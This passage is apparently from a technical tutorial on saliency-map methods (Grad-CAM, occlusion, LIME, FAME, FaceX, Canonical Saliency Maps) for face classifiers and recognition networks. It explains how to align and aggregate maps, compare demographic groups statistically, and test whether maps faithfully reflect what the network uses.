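The default settings are 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes in 2016 and would take far less on current hardware. Because the copies are random, two runs can give slightly different maps. The division into superpixels determines which regions receive a score, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains for scanned documents. An eye that shares a superpixel with the cheek therefore can't get its own score. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a network that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that no set of superpixels can explain.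 Overall skin tone or lighting could influence a face classifier in the same way, and a LIME map would not show it.

### Why faces need different maps

Researchers developed most of these methods on photographs of animals and objects, where it is useful to learn that a network used the dog and not the sofa. Face software usually crops and aligns each photograph first, so the face fills the frame. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, 2021) compared eight methods on VGG-Face, a network trained to name people. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM mostly highlighted a large area in the centre of the face. Occlusion gave much more detailed maps than Grad-CAM on these faces, although Selvaraju and colleagues had found the two methods very similar on a photograph of a cat and a dog.

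John and colleagues made this comparison by eye, and their own method builds on occlusion, projecting the maps onto a standard face so that they can be averaged. Still, the finding matters for comparisons between groups, because if a method produces a central blob for nearly every face, similar maps for two groups are weak evidence that the network relies on the same features in both.

Networks with a single yes/no output cause another problem. Suppose a positive output $y$ means "female" and a negative one means "male". Standard Grad-CAM always shows the evidence for a higher $y$, so for a face that the network labels "male", the map shows the evidence against its answer. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, therefore take the gradient of $|y|$ instead. When $y$ is negative, this reverses the sign of every weight. In the 2 × 2 example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25,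 and the map changes to

$$\text{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}-2&-0.5\\1&-0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The focus region moves from an eye to the mouth and jaw, even though the network and the photograph are the same. If a network outputs "yes" for 80% of one group and 30% of another, standard maps mix evidence for and against the network's outputs in different proportions. That alone could make the groups' average maps differ.

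When an age estimator outputs a number of years, Grad-CAM applied to that number shows only the regions that raise the estimate. To find the regions that lower it, the researcher has to reverse the sign of the gradients and make a second map.

Recognition networks usually have no class score, so researchers map the cosine similarity between two photographs' lists of numbers, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, instead:

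$$s = \frac{\varphi_1^\top \varphi_2}{\|\varphi_1\|\,\|\varphi_2\|}$$

Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient, so software can hold one photograph's list fixed and calculate the slopes of $s$ for the other photograph. For occlusion, John and colleagues covered the same region in both photographs and recorded the change in similarity relative to the threshold. The resulting map depends on both photographs. The same portrait can have one focus region when compared with a frontal photograph and another when compared with a profile, so comparing groups requires comparable pairs as well as comparable faces.

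Standard Grad-CAM averages the slopes over all positions, which assumes that a feature counts equally wherever it appears. This is true if the network averages its feature maps, but recognition networks often keep every position separate and give each its own weights. Zhang and Günther found that Grad-CAM's maps were spatially inconsistent on such networks. When they removed the highlighted pixels and measured how far accuracy fell, Grad-CAM almost always came last. An element-wise version, which does not average the slopes, did considerably better.

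### FAME

FAME (Feature Activation Map Explanation), Zhang and Günther's own method, combines gradients with changes to the photograph. It adapts a technique for making adversarial images, which are images altered to fool a network. Starting from the original photograph $x$, it repeatedly moves a copy $\bar{x}$ a small step in the direction that lowers the target:

$$\bar{x} \leftarrow \bar{x} - \eta\,\frac{\nabla}{\max|\nabla|}$$

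For a classifier, $\nabla$ is the gradient of the class score. For a recognition network, it is the gradient of the similarity $s$, with the second photograph held fixed. With $\eta = 1/255$, each step changes the most influential value in the image by one brightness level and the others by less. The map is the absolute difference $|\bar{x} - x|$ after 500 steps, converted to grey, blurred and rescaled. Replacing $s$ with $1 - s$ produces a second map, which shows the regions that lower the network's similarity score for the two faces.

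Stretching a Grad-CAM map over a face assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther also used FAME to test this assumption, by checking which pixels influenced each cell in three recognition networks. In the shallowest network, each cell depended on a fairly fixed local area, but in the two deeper ones, cells at the top of the grid depended on the middle of the face. A stretched heatmap could therefore highlight the forehead when the information came from around the nose. This casts doubt on any study that uses Grad-CAM maps of a deep network to identify which facial features it relied on, including studies of group differences.

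FAME's maps depend on an adjustable blur, and a heavy enough blur highlights nearly the whole face, so maps made with different settings are not comparable. Adversarial changes can be too faint for a person to notice, and the pixels that are easiest to exploit may not be the ones that determine the score on unaltered photographs. Zhang and Günther left transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, to future work.

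In their timings on 700 pairs, Grad-CAM took 366 seconds, FAME took 2,116 and CorrRISE took 7,426. CorrRISE covers random patches in both photographs and correlates them with the similarity. It extends RISE, which *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes as giving each pixel the average score over the random masks that leave it visible. At the measured speeds, mapping all 240,000 genuine pairs in BFW one after another would take about a day and a half with Grad-CAM, eight days with FAME and a month with CorrRISE. Running pairs in parallel would shorten this, but most studies would still need to draw a sample.

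### Maps for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text, so it has no fixed set of class scores and no similarity score. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) adapted Grad-CAM to one such model, LLaVA-NeXT. They asked it to describe the emotion in a photograph using one word from a list. When the model wrote "happiness", for example, they took the score of that token (a word or piece of a word) as the target and calculated its gradient back to a late layer of the part that processes the image. The usual averaging, weighting and ReLU then gave a map of 24 × 24 cells.

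Next they divided each photograph into face, hair, body and background, calculated the map's average value in each region, and scaled the averages to add up to 1. They left out the body for RAF-DB, a dataset of close-up faces. Its results for "happiness" were 0.374 for the background, 0.320 for the face and 0.306 for the hair. They take this kind of result as evidence that some predictions rest on irrelevant parts of the image.

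A completely uniform map would give each of the three regions 0.333, so the background is only slightly above an even share. The standard deviations are large (0.225 for the background and 0.204 for the face), so the model may rely on the face in some photographs and the background in others. In this dataset, "background" means everything outside the face box and the hair, including the neck and shoulders.

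Some photographs get no map because the model's answer contains no word from the list. If this happens more often for one group, the remaining maps are a biased sample. Dogan and colleagues limited their regional analysis to gender because age and ethnicity often depend on finer details, such as facial structure, that four regions can't separate. A study of race or age would need smaller regions, such as the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw.

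### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Runs per face | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, guided backpropagation | Weights | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel |
| CAM | Feature maps, output weights, average pooling | 1 forward | One cell (7 × 7 in ResNet-50) |
| Grad-CAM | Weights | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | One cell |
| Score-CAM | Feature maps | 1 per feature map (2,048 in ResNet-50) | One cell |
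| Occlusion | Scores only | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Patch |
| LIME | Scores only | About 1,000 | Superpixel |
| FAME | Weights | 500 forward and backward | Pixel, before blurring |

For a commercial service that returns a confidence score, only occlusion and LIME are possible. Occlusion is usually better for comparing groups, because its patches can be the same on every aligned face, while LIME's superpixels follow the contours of each photograph. If the service returns only a label, most patches will not change the label and the map will be almost empty.

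When the weights are available, the choice of method depends on the size of the feature. Grad-CAM is adequate for checking whether a gender classifier uses the hair or the background, but it is too coarse to separate the eyelid from the eyebrow. A small occlusion patch works better for that. Wrinkles and skin texture need a pixel-level method, though guided backpropagation tends to highlight sharp edges whether or not the network uses them. For a recognition network, the reasonable options are occlusion on pairs, element-wise Grad-CAM and FAME.

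The researcher must also choose which score to map for faces the network misclassifies. If it labels a woman "male", the map for "male" shows what supported the mistake, and the map for "female" shows any evidence for the right answer. Both are useful, but always mapping the predicted category would mix evidence for "male" with evidence for "female", especially in the group with more errors. Zhang and Günther's classification tests used only photographs that every network had classified correctly. That is sensible for comparing methods, but a study of an error gap also needs the misclassified faces.

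## Combining maps from many faces and comparing groups

A single saliency map is weak evidence about a group, because maps vary widely even between photographs of the same person. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, measured which parts of celebrities' faces contributed most to the output of nine face recognition networks. For one celebrity, the nose contained 17.6% of the most influential pixels on average, but the figure ranged from 4.3% to 44.0%. The researchers suggest lighting, expression and camera angle as reasons for this variation, though differences between the networks may also contribute.

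A claim about a group needs a summary of many maps, because a researcher who looks at only a few can also miss a cue that is common in the training data. In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) trained a gender classifier on photographs in which 99% of the women and 1% of the men wore lipstick. Grad-CAM maps of six random faces did not consistently highlight the mouth, so someone who saw only two or three of them could easily have missed the lipstick.

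### Why maps need aligning first

Averaging saliency maps only makes sense if each position corresponds to the same part of the face in every map. The usual alignment puts the eyes in fixed places, but not the mouth or jaw. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe two photographs taken from similar angles. The eyebrows lined up well, but the expressions differed, so the left edge of the lips in one photograph landed on the cheek in the other.

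Face shape, which can differ between groups, causes a similar problem. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) aligned faces by the eyes and found that men's faces still extended further than women's from the centre to the jawline. Beards may explain part of this, since the software counted facial hair as skin. If the mouth were ten pixels lower on average in one group, subtracting one group's mean map from the other's would leave a bright band and a dark band around the mouth, even if the network relied on it equally in both groups.

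### Canonical Saliency Maps

John and colleagues avoid much of this problem by transferring every map to the same "canonical" face, a standard frontal face with a neutral expression. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a 3D face model to the photograph and to the canonical face. Each point of the model, such as the tip of the nose, then has a position in both images.
2. Cover a small patch around one of these points in the photograph with black, run the network again, and record the drop in its confidence in the correct category. Most of their experiments used patches of 15 × 15 pixels.
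3. Add this drop to every pixel in a patch around the same point on the canonical face, and count how often each pixel has received a value.
4. Repeat this for the other points, then divide each pixel's total by its count.
5. Average the finished maps of all the photographs.

If $d_n$ is the drop for point $n$, the value at pixel $x$ of the canonical face is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{n\,:\,x \in B_n} d_n, \qquad V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(x)$$

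Here $B_n$ is the patch around point $n$ on the canonical face, and $C(x)$ is the number of patches that include $x$. $P_i$ is the map for photograph $i$, and $V$ is the mean of the maps for all $N$ photographs.

The division in step 4 is necessary because the model's points are unevenly spread across a flat image. They are dense at the sides of the face, where the surface curves away, and sparse on the nose. Suppose three patches include a pixel at the side of the face, each with a drop of 0.10, while one patch includes a pixel on the nose, with a drop of 0.20. The totals are 0.30 and 0.20, so the side of the face looks more important. Dividing by the number of patches gives 0.10 for the side and 0.20 for the nose. In John and colleagues' own example, the nose stood out only after this correction.

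They applied the method to networks with the same architecture but different tasks. The mean map for recognising identity highlighted the eyes and nose, while the map for age covered many parts of the face. The map for gender highlighted the corners of the eyes, so they tested the effect of eye make-up.

To test whether full alignment produced better mean maps, they made maps from three versions of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs: the originals, photographs aligned by a few key points, and photographs fully aligned to the canonical face. They then darkened the areas that each mean map highlighted and measured how much the network's confidence fell. Full alignment performed best on all three of their measures.

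But the comparison may overstate the benefit of alignment. In the canonical version, the covering patch covered only points on the face, while in the other two versions it moved over the whole photograph, including the background. John and colleagues also gave all the maps the same total brightness before darkening the photographs, so a map with more brightness in the background had less on the face.

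Full alignment doesn't remove every effect of pose either. The published algorithm doesn't check whether a point is visible. In a half-profile photograph, some points on the far cheek are hidden behind the nose, so a patch placed there covers the nose instead. The drop in confidence from covering the nose then appears on the cheek of the canonical face. If one group has more half-profile photographs, its mean map will contain more of these errors.

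John and colleagues also tested how many photographs a mean map needs. For face recognition, the main pattern was visible after 100 random photographs, and the map hardly changed after about 1,000. They judged this by eye for one network, and comparing two groups requires more precision than seeing a general pattern. If a region's score has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, which is about the figure for the nose in the celebrity above, then the standard error of the difference between two groups is

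$$\sqrt{\frac{7^2}{n}+\frac{7^2}{n}}$$

With $n = 100$ photographs per group, this is about 1 percentage point, and with 1,000 it is about 0.3. Both figures assume that every photograph shows a different person.

A mean map can also hide differences between faces. If a network uses only the eyes in half the photographs and only the mouth in the other half, the mean map may look the same as if it used both in every photograph. *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* therefore includes variation maps alongside its nearly identical mean maps.

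### Scoring named regions with FaceX

A researcher can score each part of the face instead of comparing maps pixel by pixel. FaceX, the method from Sarridis and colleagues, uses 19 regions: skin, nose, mouth, upper and lower lip, hair, neck, background, clothing, hat, eyeglasses, earrings, necklace, and the left and right eyes, eyebrows and ears. A face parser, a network that assigns each pixel to one of these regions, outlines them in each photograph. Researchers can therefore compare the eyes across photographs, wherever they appear, without aligning each map to a standard face.

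FaceX makes a Grad-CAM map for each photograph and calculates the average value inside each region. It then averages these values over all the photographs that contain the region:

$$\text{IoR}_r = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_i \frac{\sum_p G_i(p)\,M_{ir}(p)}{\sum_p M_{ir}(p)}$$

Here $G_i(p)$ is the map's value at pixel $p$ of photograph $i$, $M_{ir}(p)$ is 1 inside region $r$ and 0 elsewhere, $N_r$ is the number of photographs that contain the region, and IoR stands for "intersection over region". Because the formula divides by the region's area, a small region such as the lips can rank above a large one such as the skin. FaceX colours a drawing of a face by these scores and shows the image patches with the highest values in each region. These patches can suggest what mattered about a region, such as hair colour if all the hair patches show blond hair.

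To test FaceX, Sarridis and colleagues trained 12 networks to predict gender or age from photographs in which one visible feature matched the answer 99% of the time. If FaceX works, it should rank the region containing that feature near the top. On average, that region ranked 2.25 out of 19. The mouth ranked first for smiles, and a lip region ranked first for lipstick. The lowest rank was sixth, for eyeglasses in a gender classifier, where the eyes, eyebrows and nose ranked higher.

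In another 12 tests, two features matched the answer. FaceX ranked one of their regions first in 11 of the tests, but the other region had an average rank of only 6.67. A network that has learned one easy cue may not use the second, so the lower rank isn't necessarily an error by FaceX. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that planting a cue in the training data doesn't guarantee that the network uses it, so the ranks are an imperfect test.

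Grad-CAM's cells are also too coarse to separate some features, since one cell can cover both the glasses and the eyes behind them. Sarridis and colleagues recommend enlarging the photographs to about 512 × 512 pixels where the network allows, which gives a map with more cells. But a network may make different mistakes on enlarged photographs, so the researcher should also measure the error gap at that size.

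Region scores are now part of standard auditing software. MAI-BIAS's *Image explanations* uses FaceX to produce a heatmap and a set of patches for each region. These are useful for finding suspicious cues, but not for deciding whether two groups differ by more than chance.

### Region shares for individual people

Borsukiewicz and colleagues used a similar face parser but a different score, the share of the most influential pixels that lie in each region. They studied 1,000 celebrities, with 10 to 20 photographs each. For pairs of photographs of the same person, they used gradients of the cosine similarity to find the pixels that contributed most to recognition, and kept the top 1%. These are the results for three of the ten people in their published table, averaged over the networks:

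| Region | Person 1 | Person 4 | Person 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face skin | 56.7% | 52.2% | 42.3% |
| Nose | 17.6% | 25.1% | 22.9% |
| Both eyebrows | 5.2% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Both eyes | 4.4% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.0% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| Hair | 1.0% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Background | 5.7% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Person 9's glasses probably explain why the networks seem to ignore the eyes, because the parser labels each pixel as either "eye" or "eyeglasses". Older people wear glasses more often, so comparing age groups could show a lower share for the eyes in the older group even if the networks rely equally on that part of the face in both groups. Combining the eyes and eyeglasses into one region would avoid this. The large "face skin" category is also a problem because it combines the forehead, cheeks and chin.

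The shares also depend on technical settings. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues kept fewer pixels, the shares of the nose, eyes and eyebrows rose, while those of the hair and background fell. The layer matters too. With all positive values counted, the eyes' share in one of the networks was 4.6% in an early layer and 1.1% in a later one. Shares from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same settings.

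Maps of the same person were much more alike than maps of different people. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), average similarity was 0.20 to 0.57 for the same person and 0.04 to 0.13 for different people, depending on the network and layer. Part of this difference could arise because Borsukiewicz and colleagues aligned each photograph to a reference photograph of the same person. But a second measure, which is less sensitive to small shifts in position, showed the same pattern. Twenty maps of one person therefore contain much less information about a group than one map from each of twenty people.

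### A procedure for comparing two groups

Showing average maps side by side, as Nagpal and colleagues did for networks trained on different races, leaves it unclear how much of the difference is due to chance or to the photographs. The following steps address both problems:

1. Choose the network, saliency method, settings, regions and category to map before looking at any results.
2. Match the two groups' photographs for pose, lighting and quality.
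3. Make a map for each photograph and divide it by its total, so that its values add up to 1.
4. Add up the values in each region to get the region's share.
5. Average the shares for each person, and compare the groups with a permutation test that keeps all of a person's photographs together.

For a map $G_i$ without negative values, steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$s_{ir} = \frac{\sum_p G_i(p)\,M_{ir}(p)}{\sum_p G_i(p)}$$

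If a map has negative values, the researcher should calculate separate shares for the evidence for and against the category.

Even "balanced" datasets need this kind of matching. Wu and Bowyer found that average brightness in BFW and two similar datasets ranged from below 10 to above 220 on a scale of 0 to 255. They built a more uniform test set by keeping only faces turned or tilted by at most 20 degrees, with a brightness between about 116 and 199 and a minimum score from two automatic quality checks. For each dataset, they used White men to set the threshold in the same way. The false match rate for Asian women was 5.3% on BFW and 1.6% on the new set. Some of this improvement may have come from removing photographs labelled with the wrong person, but the gap between the groups remained large.

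Matching on brightness requires care when the groups differ in skin colour, because a face can be dark in a photograph due to the lighting or the skin. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) studied mugshots of White and Black women from MORPH. Depending on the type of image, median facial skin brightness was 179 to 196 for White women and 118 to 137 for Black women. Requiring the same brightness in both groups would tend to select unusually dim photographs of White women and unusually bright ones of Black women.

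For recognition, Pangelinan and colleagues instead matched pairs of photographs by the difference in brightness within each pair. White women originally had lower similarity scores for photographs of the same person. In the 1,000 best-matched pairs per group, the distance between the two groups' scores was 46.8% smaller. When they selected pairs by how brightness was distributed across the face, the distance was up to 57.6% smaller. The photographs were mugshots taken under nominally controlled lighting, so lighting could matter even more in photographs from the internet.

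A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the group labels and recalculates the difference each time, which shows how often a difference this large would arise if the labels didn't matter. In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) explain how to do this when related measurements have to stay together as a block. Here, each block is one person's photographs. Blocks should have the same size and structure to be interchangeable, so it is best to use the same number of photographs per person. If the researcher has matched each person in one group with a person in the other, the shuffle should swap labels only within these pairs.

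### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a gender classifier relies more on the eyes in group A than in group B (all the numbers are invented). In one photograph, the map's values add up to 30 in the eye region and 100 over the whole image, so the share of the eyes is 0.30. In a second photograph of the same person, the sums are 13 and 50, which gives 0.26. The researcher repeats this for 25 photographs of each person and averages the results:

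| | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Group B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The difference between the group means is 0.06. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so the researcher can try all of them. Only four produce a difference of at least 0.06 in either direction: the real grouping, the grouping that swaps 0.28 and 0.29, and the same two with the labels A and B reversed. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 0.057. This is some evidence of a difference, but the p-value is slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

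A test that treated the 200 photographs as independent would give a very different answer. If the shares for each person's photographs have a standard deviation of 0.07, the difference would be more than five standard errors, with a p-value far below one in a million. The extra photographs make each person's average more precise, but the sample still contains only eight people.

Having too few people can also seriously limit real studies. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* found that expression classifiers were less accurate on South Asian children than on White children (53% against 61%). The difference was statistically significant when the analysis resampled children instead of images ($p = 0.02$), but the paper calls the result exploratory because it included only ten South Asian children. A comparison of saliency maps based on those ten children would also be exploratory.

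### Choices that can create a difference

Some studies map only the photographs with the highest scores, because these give the clearest heatmaps. Suppose a researcher keeps photographs with a confidence above 0.9, and these include 80% of group A but 30% of group B. The maps for group B then come from an unusual minority, perhaps people who wear lipstick or face the camera directly. Mapping a random sample from each group avoids this problem. FaceX's patches have a similar limitation, because they show the strongest examples of each region, not typical ones.

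Mapping the predicted category can turn a difference in errors into a difference in maps. Suppose the mouth has a share of 0.20 on maps for correct answers and 0.50 on maps for wrong ones, in both groups. If the error rate is 2% in group A and 20% in group B, the average shares are

$$0.98 \times 0.20 + 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.206, \qquad 0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.260$$

The network appears to rely more on the mouth in group B, but only because it misclassifies more faces in that group, so it would be wrong to use this difference to explain the mistakes. Mapping the true category, as John and colleagues did, means every map shows which regions affect the score for the correct answer, but the maps of misclassified faces can still look different. Reporting the maps for correctly and incorrectly classified faces separately shows this difference.

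Dividing each map by its total also has a drawback. The shares always add up to 1, so a change in one region alters the shares of the others. Suppose covering the eyes has the same effect in both groups, with a sum of 30 on each map. If the rest of the map adds up to 70 in group A, the eyes' share is 0.30. If the mouth matters more in group B and the rest adds up to 120, the eyes' share falls to 0.20, although their influence is the same. Normalising can also make a nearly empty map count as much as a strong one. But without it, photographs with large drops in confidence dominate the average, as they can in Canonical Saliency Maps. Reporting both versions is safest.

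Black patches can also create a difference between groups if they affect lighter skin more. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues blacked out random pixels as a control, similarity scores fell most for East Asian and White faces. They attribute this partly to skin tone. Covering random parts of the face in both groups is a good way to measure this effect before interpreting an occlusion map.

Testing many regions makes a false positive likely. If 19 tests were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or about 62%. Testing every point of a map involves many more comparisons. Research on eye movements has long dealt with the same problem. For example, *Adults Scan Own- and Other-Race Faces Differently* tests both named regions and individual points, with a correction for the number of points.

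A permutation test can include such a correction. For each shuffle, the researcher calculates the difference for every region, divides it by its standard error, and records only the largest value. A region's real difference, divided by its standard error in the same way, has to be larger than 95% of these maximum values. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. In the example with eight people, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029, so no region could pass this cut-off.

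## Checking that a map reflects the network

A difference between two groups' maps can pass a permutation test and still have nothing to do with what the network learned. It could come from the photographs, or from a saliency method that works better on one group's faces. So the researcher also has to test the maps' faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what the network uses. The maps can't be checked directly, because nobody has a list of the features a trained face classifier relies on.

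Many researchers don't check that a saliency map reflects the network. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites a review of 381 papers on explaining AI systems, only 5% of which focused on evaluating the explanations in any depth.

### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so if a map stays the same when the weights are replaced with random numbers, it can't be showing anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised a trained network one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, and made a new map after each step until no trained weights remained. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a network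 trained on the correct labels.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map however many layers were randomised, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any training. Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a blank image to the photograph, gave a mixed result. Its map of a bird still looked like a bird after many layers were randomised, so someone comparing the maps by eye would probably have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values had lost all correlation with the original.

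John and colleagues ran the test on their face-recognition network, randomising the last one, two, three and then four layers. Their mean map became more disordered as they randomised more layers, and they concluded that their method passes. However, they judged the maps by eye, and 12 of the network's 16 layers kept their trained weights throughout.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result of this test depends on the task. If a picture contains a single centred object, even an untrained network's map may highlight that object, so a sound method can appear to fail. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. Cropped and aligned face images are much like pictures of a single centred object,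 so some similarity between the maps of trained and untrained face classifiers is to be expected.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation test, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. They also pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a plain background, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. The researchers also covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, did much better than plain gradients on this measure.

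Binder and colleagues conclude that nobody should accept or reject a method on this test alone, which seems right. A map that doesn't change at all is still a bad sign, but a change is only weak evidence that the map reflects the network.

### Darkening the highlighted area

If a map is faithful, removing what it highlights should hurt the network's performance. John and colleagues multiply each photograph $I$ by the inverse of its map $H$, which darkens the highlighted area:

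$$E = (1-H)\odot I$$

They then calculate how much confidence the network loses, as a percentage of what it started with:

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\max\big(0,\;M(I_n)-M(E_n)\big)}{M(I_n)}$$

$M(I_n)$ is the confidence for the original photograph $n$ and $M(E_n)$ is the confidence for the darkened copy. Here is the calculation for four invented photographs:

| Original confidence | After darkening | Drop |
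|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 80% |

The Average Drop is 155/4, or about 39%. The third photograph counts as zero because its confidence rose, so John and colleagues also report the share of photographs where confidence rises (here 25%). Because the drop is relative, a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 counts as 20% and a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 as 11%. Two groups with different starting confidence can therefore have different Average Drops even if darkening lowers confidence by the same amount in both.

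Other versions of this test instead keep the highlighted area and hide the rest. John and colleagues found this unsuitable for faces because their networks were more confident when most of the face was visible, and a map that missed the face altogether could get a good score by leaving the photograph almost unchanged.

John and colleagues' canonical maps beat Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on every measure. But canonical maps are made by blacking out parts of the face, so they were likely to do well on this test. Filling the area with blur or with another person's skin would be a more independent check. John and colleagues also asked about 150 people to judge gender or expression from the darkened photographs, and people made the most mistakes when the canonical maps determined which areas were darkened. This shows that the highlighted areas matter to people, but it doesn't test whether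 they matter to the network.

Zhang and Günther ran the removal test on recognition networks and averaged the accuracy over all the steps, so a lower figure means a better map. With their deepest network, on pairs of frontal and profile photographs, the average was 74.9% for Grad-CAM, 59.3% for its element-wise version and 55.8% for FAME. But on one set of plain frontal portraits, all five methods scored 50.6%, so the test couldn't distinguish good maps from bad ones there.

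Darkening almost any part of a face lowers the network's confidence, partly because its training images contained no faces with blacked-out patches. The researcher should therefore darken both the area the map highlights and a random area of the same size, then compare the drops in confidence.

### Planting a shortcut

A researcher can also train a network to rely on a known feature, then check whether the map shows it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For the hands, the task was to estimate bone age, and they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background.

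The researchers checked that each network had learned the shortcut. They took untagged images that the network didn't classify as "pre-puberty", added the tag, and counted how many switched to "pre-puberty". They considered a network biased if more than 85% switched, and normal if less than 10% switched for every signal and category.

They then measured how similar the maps were on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated pictures score close to 0. These results are for the tag on hand X-rays, where the "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

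| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Biased and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The maps find the tag in the first row, but the second row is nearly as high even though its network ignores the tag. A researcher who saw only one of these maps could easily conclude that a sound network was using the shortcut. In the third row, the researcher doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Guided backpropagation then gives similar maps for the two networks, so the problem doesn't show. The gradient maps differ more, but without a tag in the image, the researcher can't tell that the tag is the cause. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researcher knew about it.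 This is a concern for work on race, because lighting, image quality and skin tone are also spread over a large area.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gave the biased classifier a median of 3, whether or not anyone had warned them about shortcuts. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received a warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a network depends on a concept the user names in advance.

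They advise using saliency maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible feature, on images that contain the feature and for the category it is tied to. In an earlier example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a network for telling doctors from nurses labelled several female doctors as nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. The example is convincing because they then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

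*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some methods can detect unknown shortcuts. It tests this by comparing explanations of biased and unbiased networks, but an auditor of a commercial classifier rarely has an unbiased copy for comparison.

Results since then depend on the set-up. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned that a small white marker in the top-left corner meant "automobile". On images with the marker, Grad-CAM's highest point was always in that corner. On images without it, the highest point was still there 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. However, a marker that is always in the same corner is about the easiest case to test. In a similar experiment with a planted patch, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the patch on a misclassified image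 that didn't contain it, and recommends examining the training images instead.

Combining many saliency maps helps check that they reflect the network. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the saliency in each segment of an image and collects the results in a table. This method exposed planted shortcuts even when few images contained them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks blocks of each image by importance and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings from three networks.

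### How much a coarse map can separate

Many recognition networks take a face of 112 × 112 pixels and end with feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell is 16 pixels wide. The fourth row of cells covers pixels 48 to 64, counting from the top of the photograph. A pupil at 52 and a wrinkle directly below it at 62 fall into the same cell. Grad-CAM gives them the same value, so the map can't show whether an age estimator relied on the pupil or the wrinkle.

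Stretching the map to the size of the photograph doesn't recover the detail. Stretching puts the cell's full value at its centre, pixel 56, and the value fades to zero over the next 16 pixels in each direction. The pupil gets 75% of the full value, the wrinkle gets 63%, and an eyebrow at pixel 44 gets 25%, even though the eyebrow is outside the cell.

Coarse cells can also exaggerate small differences in face shape. If the mouth is at pixel 94 on average in one group and at 98 in the other, the two positions fall on either side of the cell border at 96. The bright area could then move by a whole cell, making a 4-pixel difference in anatomy look like a 16-pixel difference in the area the network uses. In practice, neighbouring cells share information, which reduces this shift. An earlier layer with 14 × 14 cells halves the cell width but is further from the network's final output. No resolution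 can separate eyeglasses from the eyes behind them.

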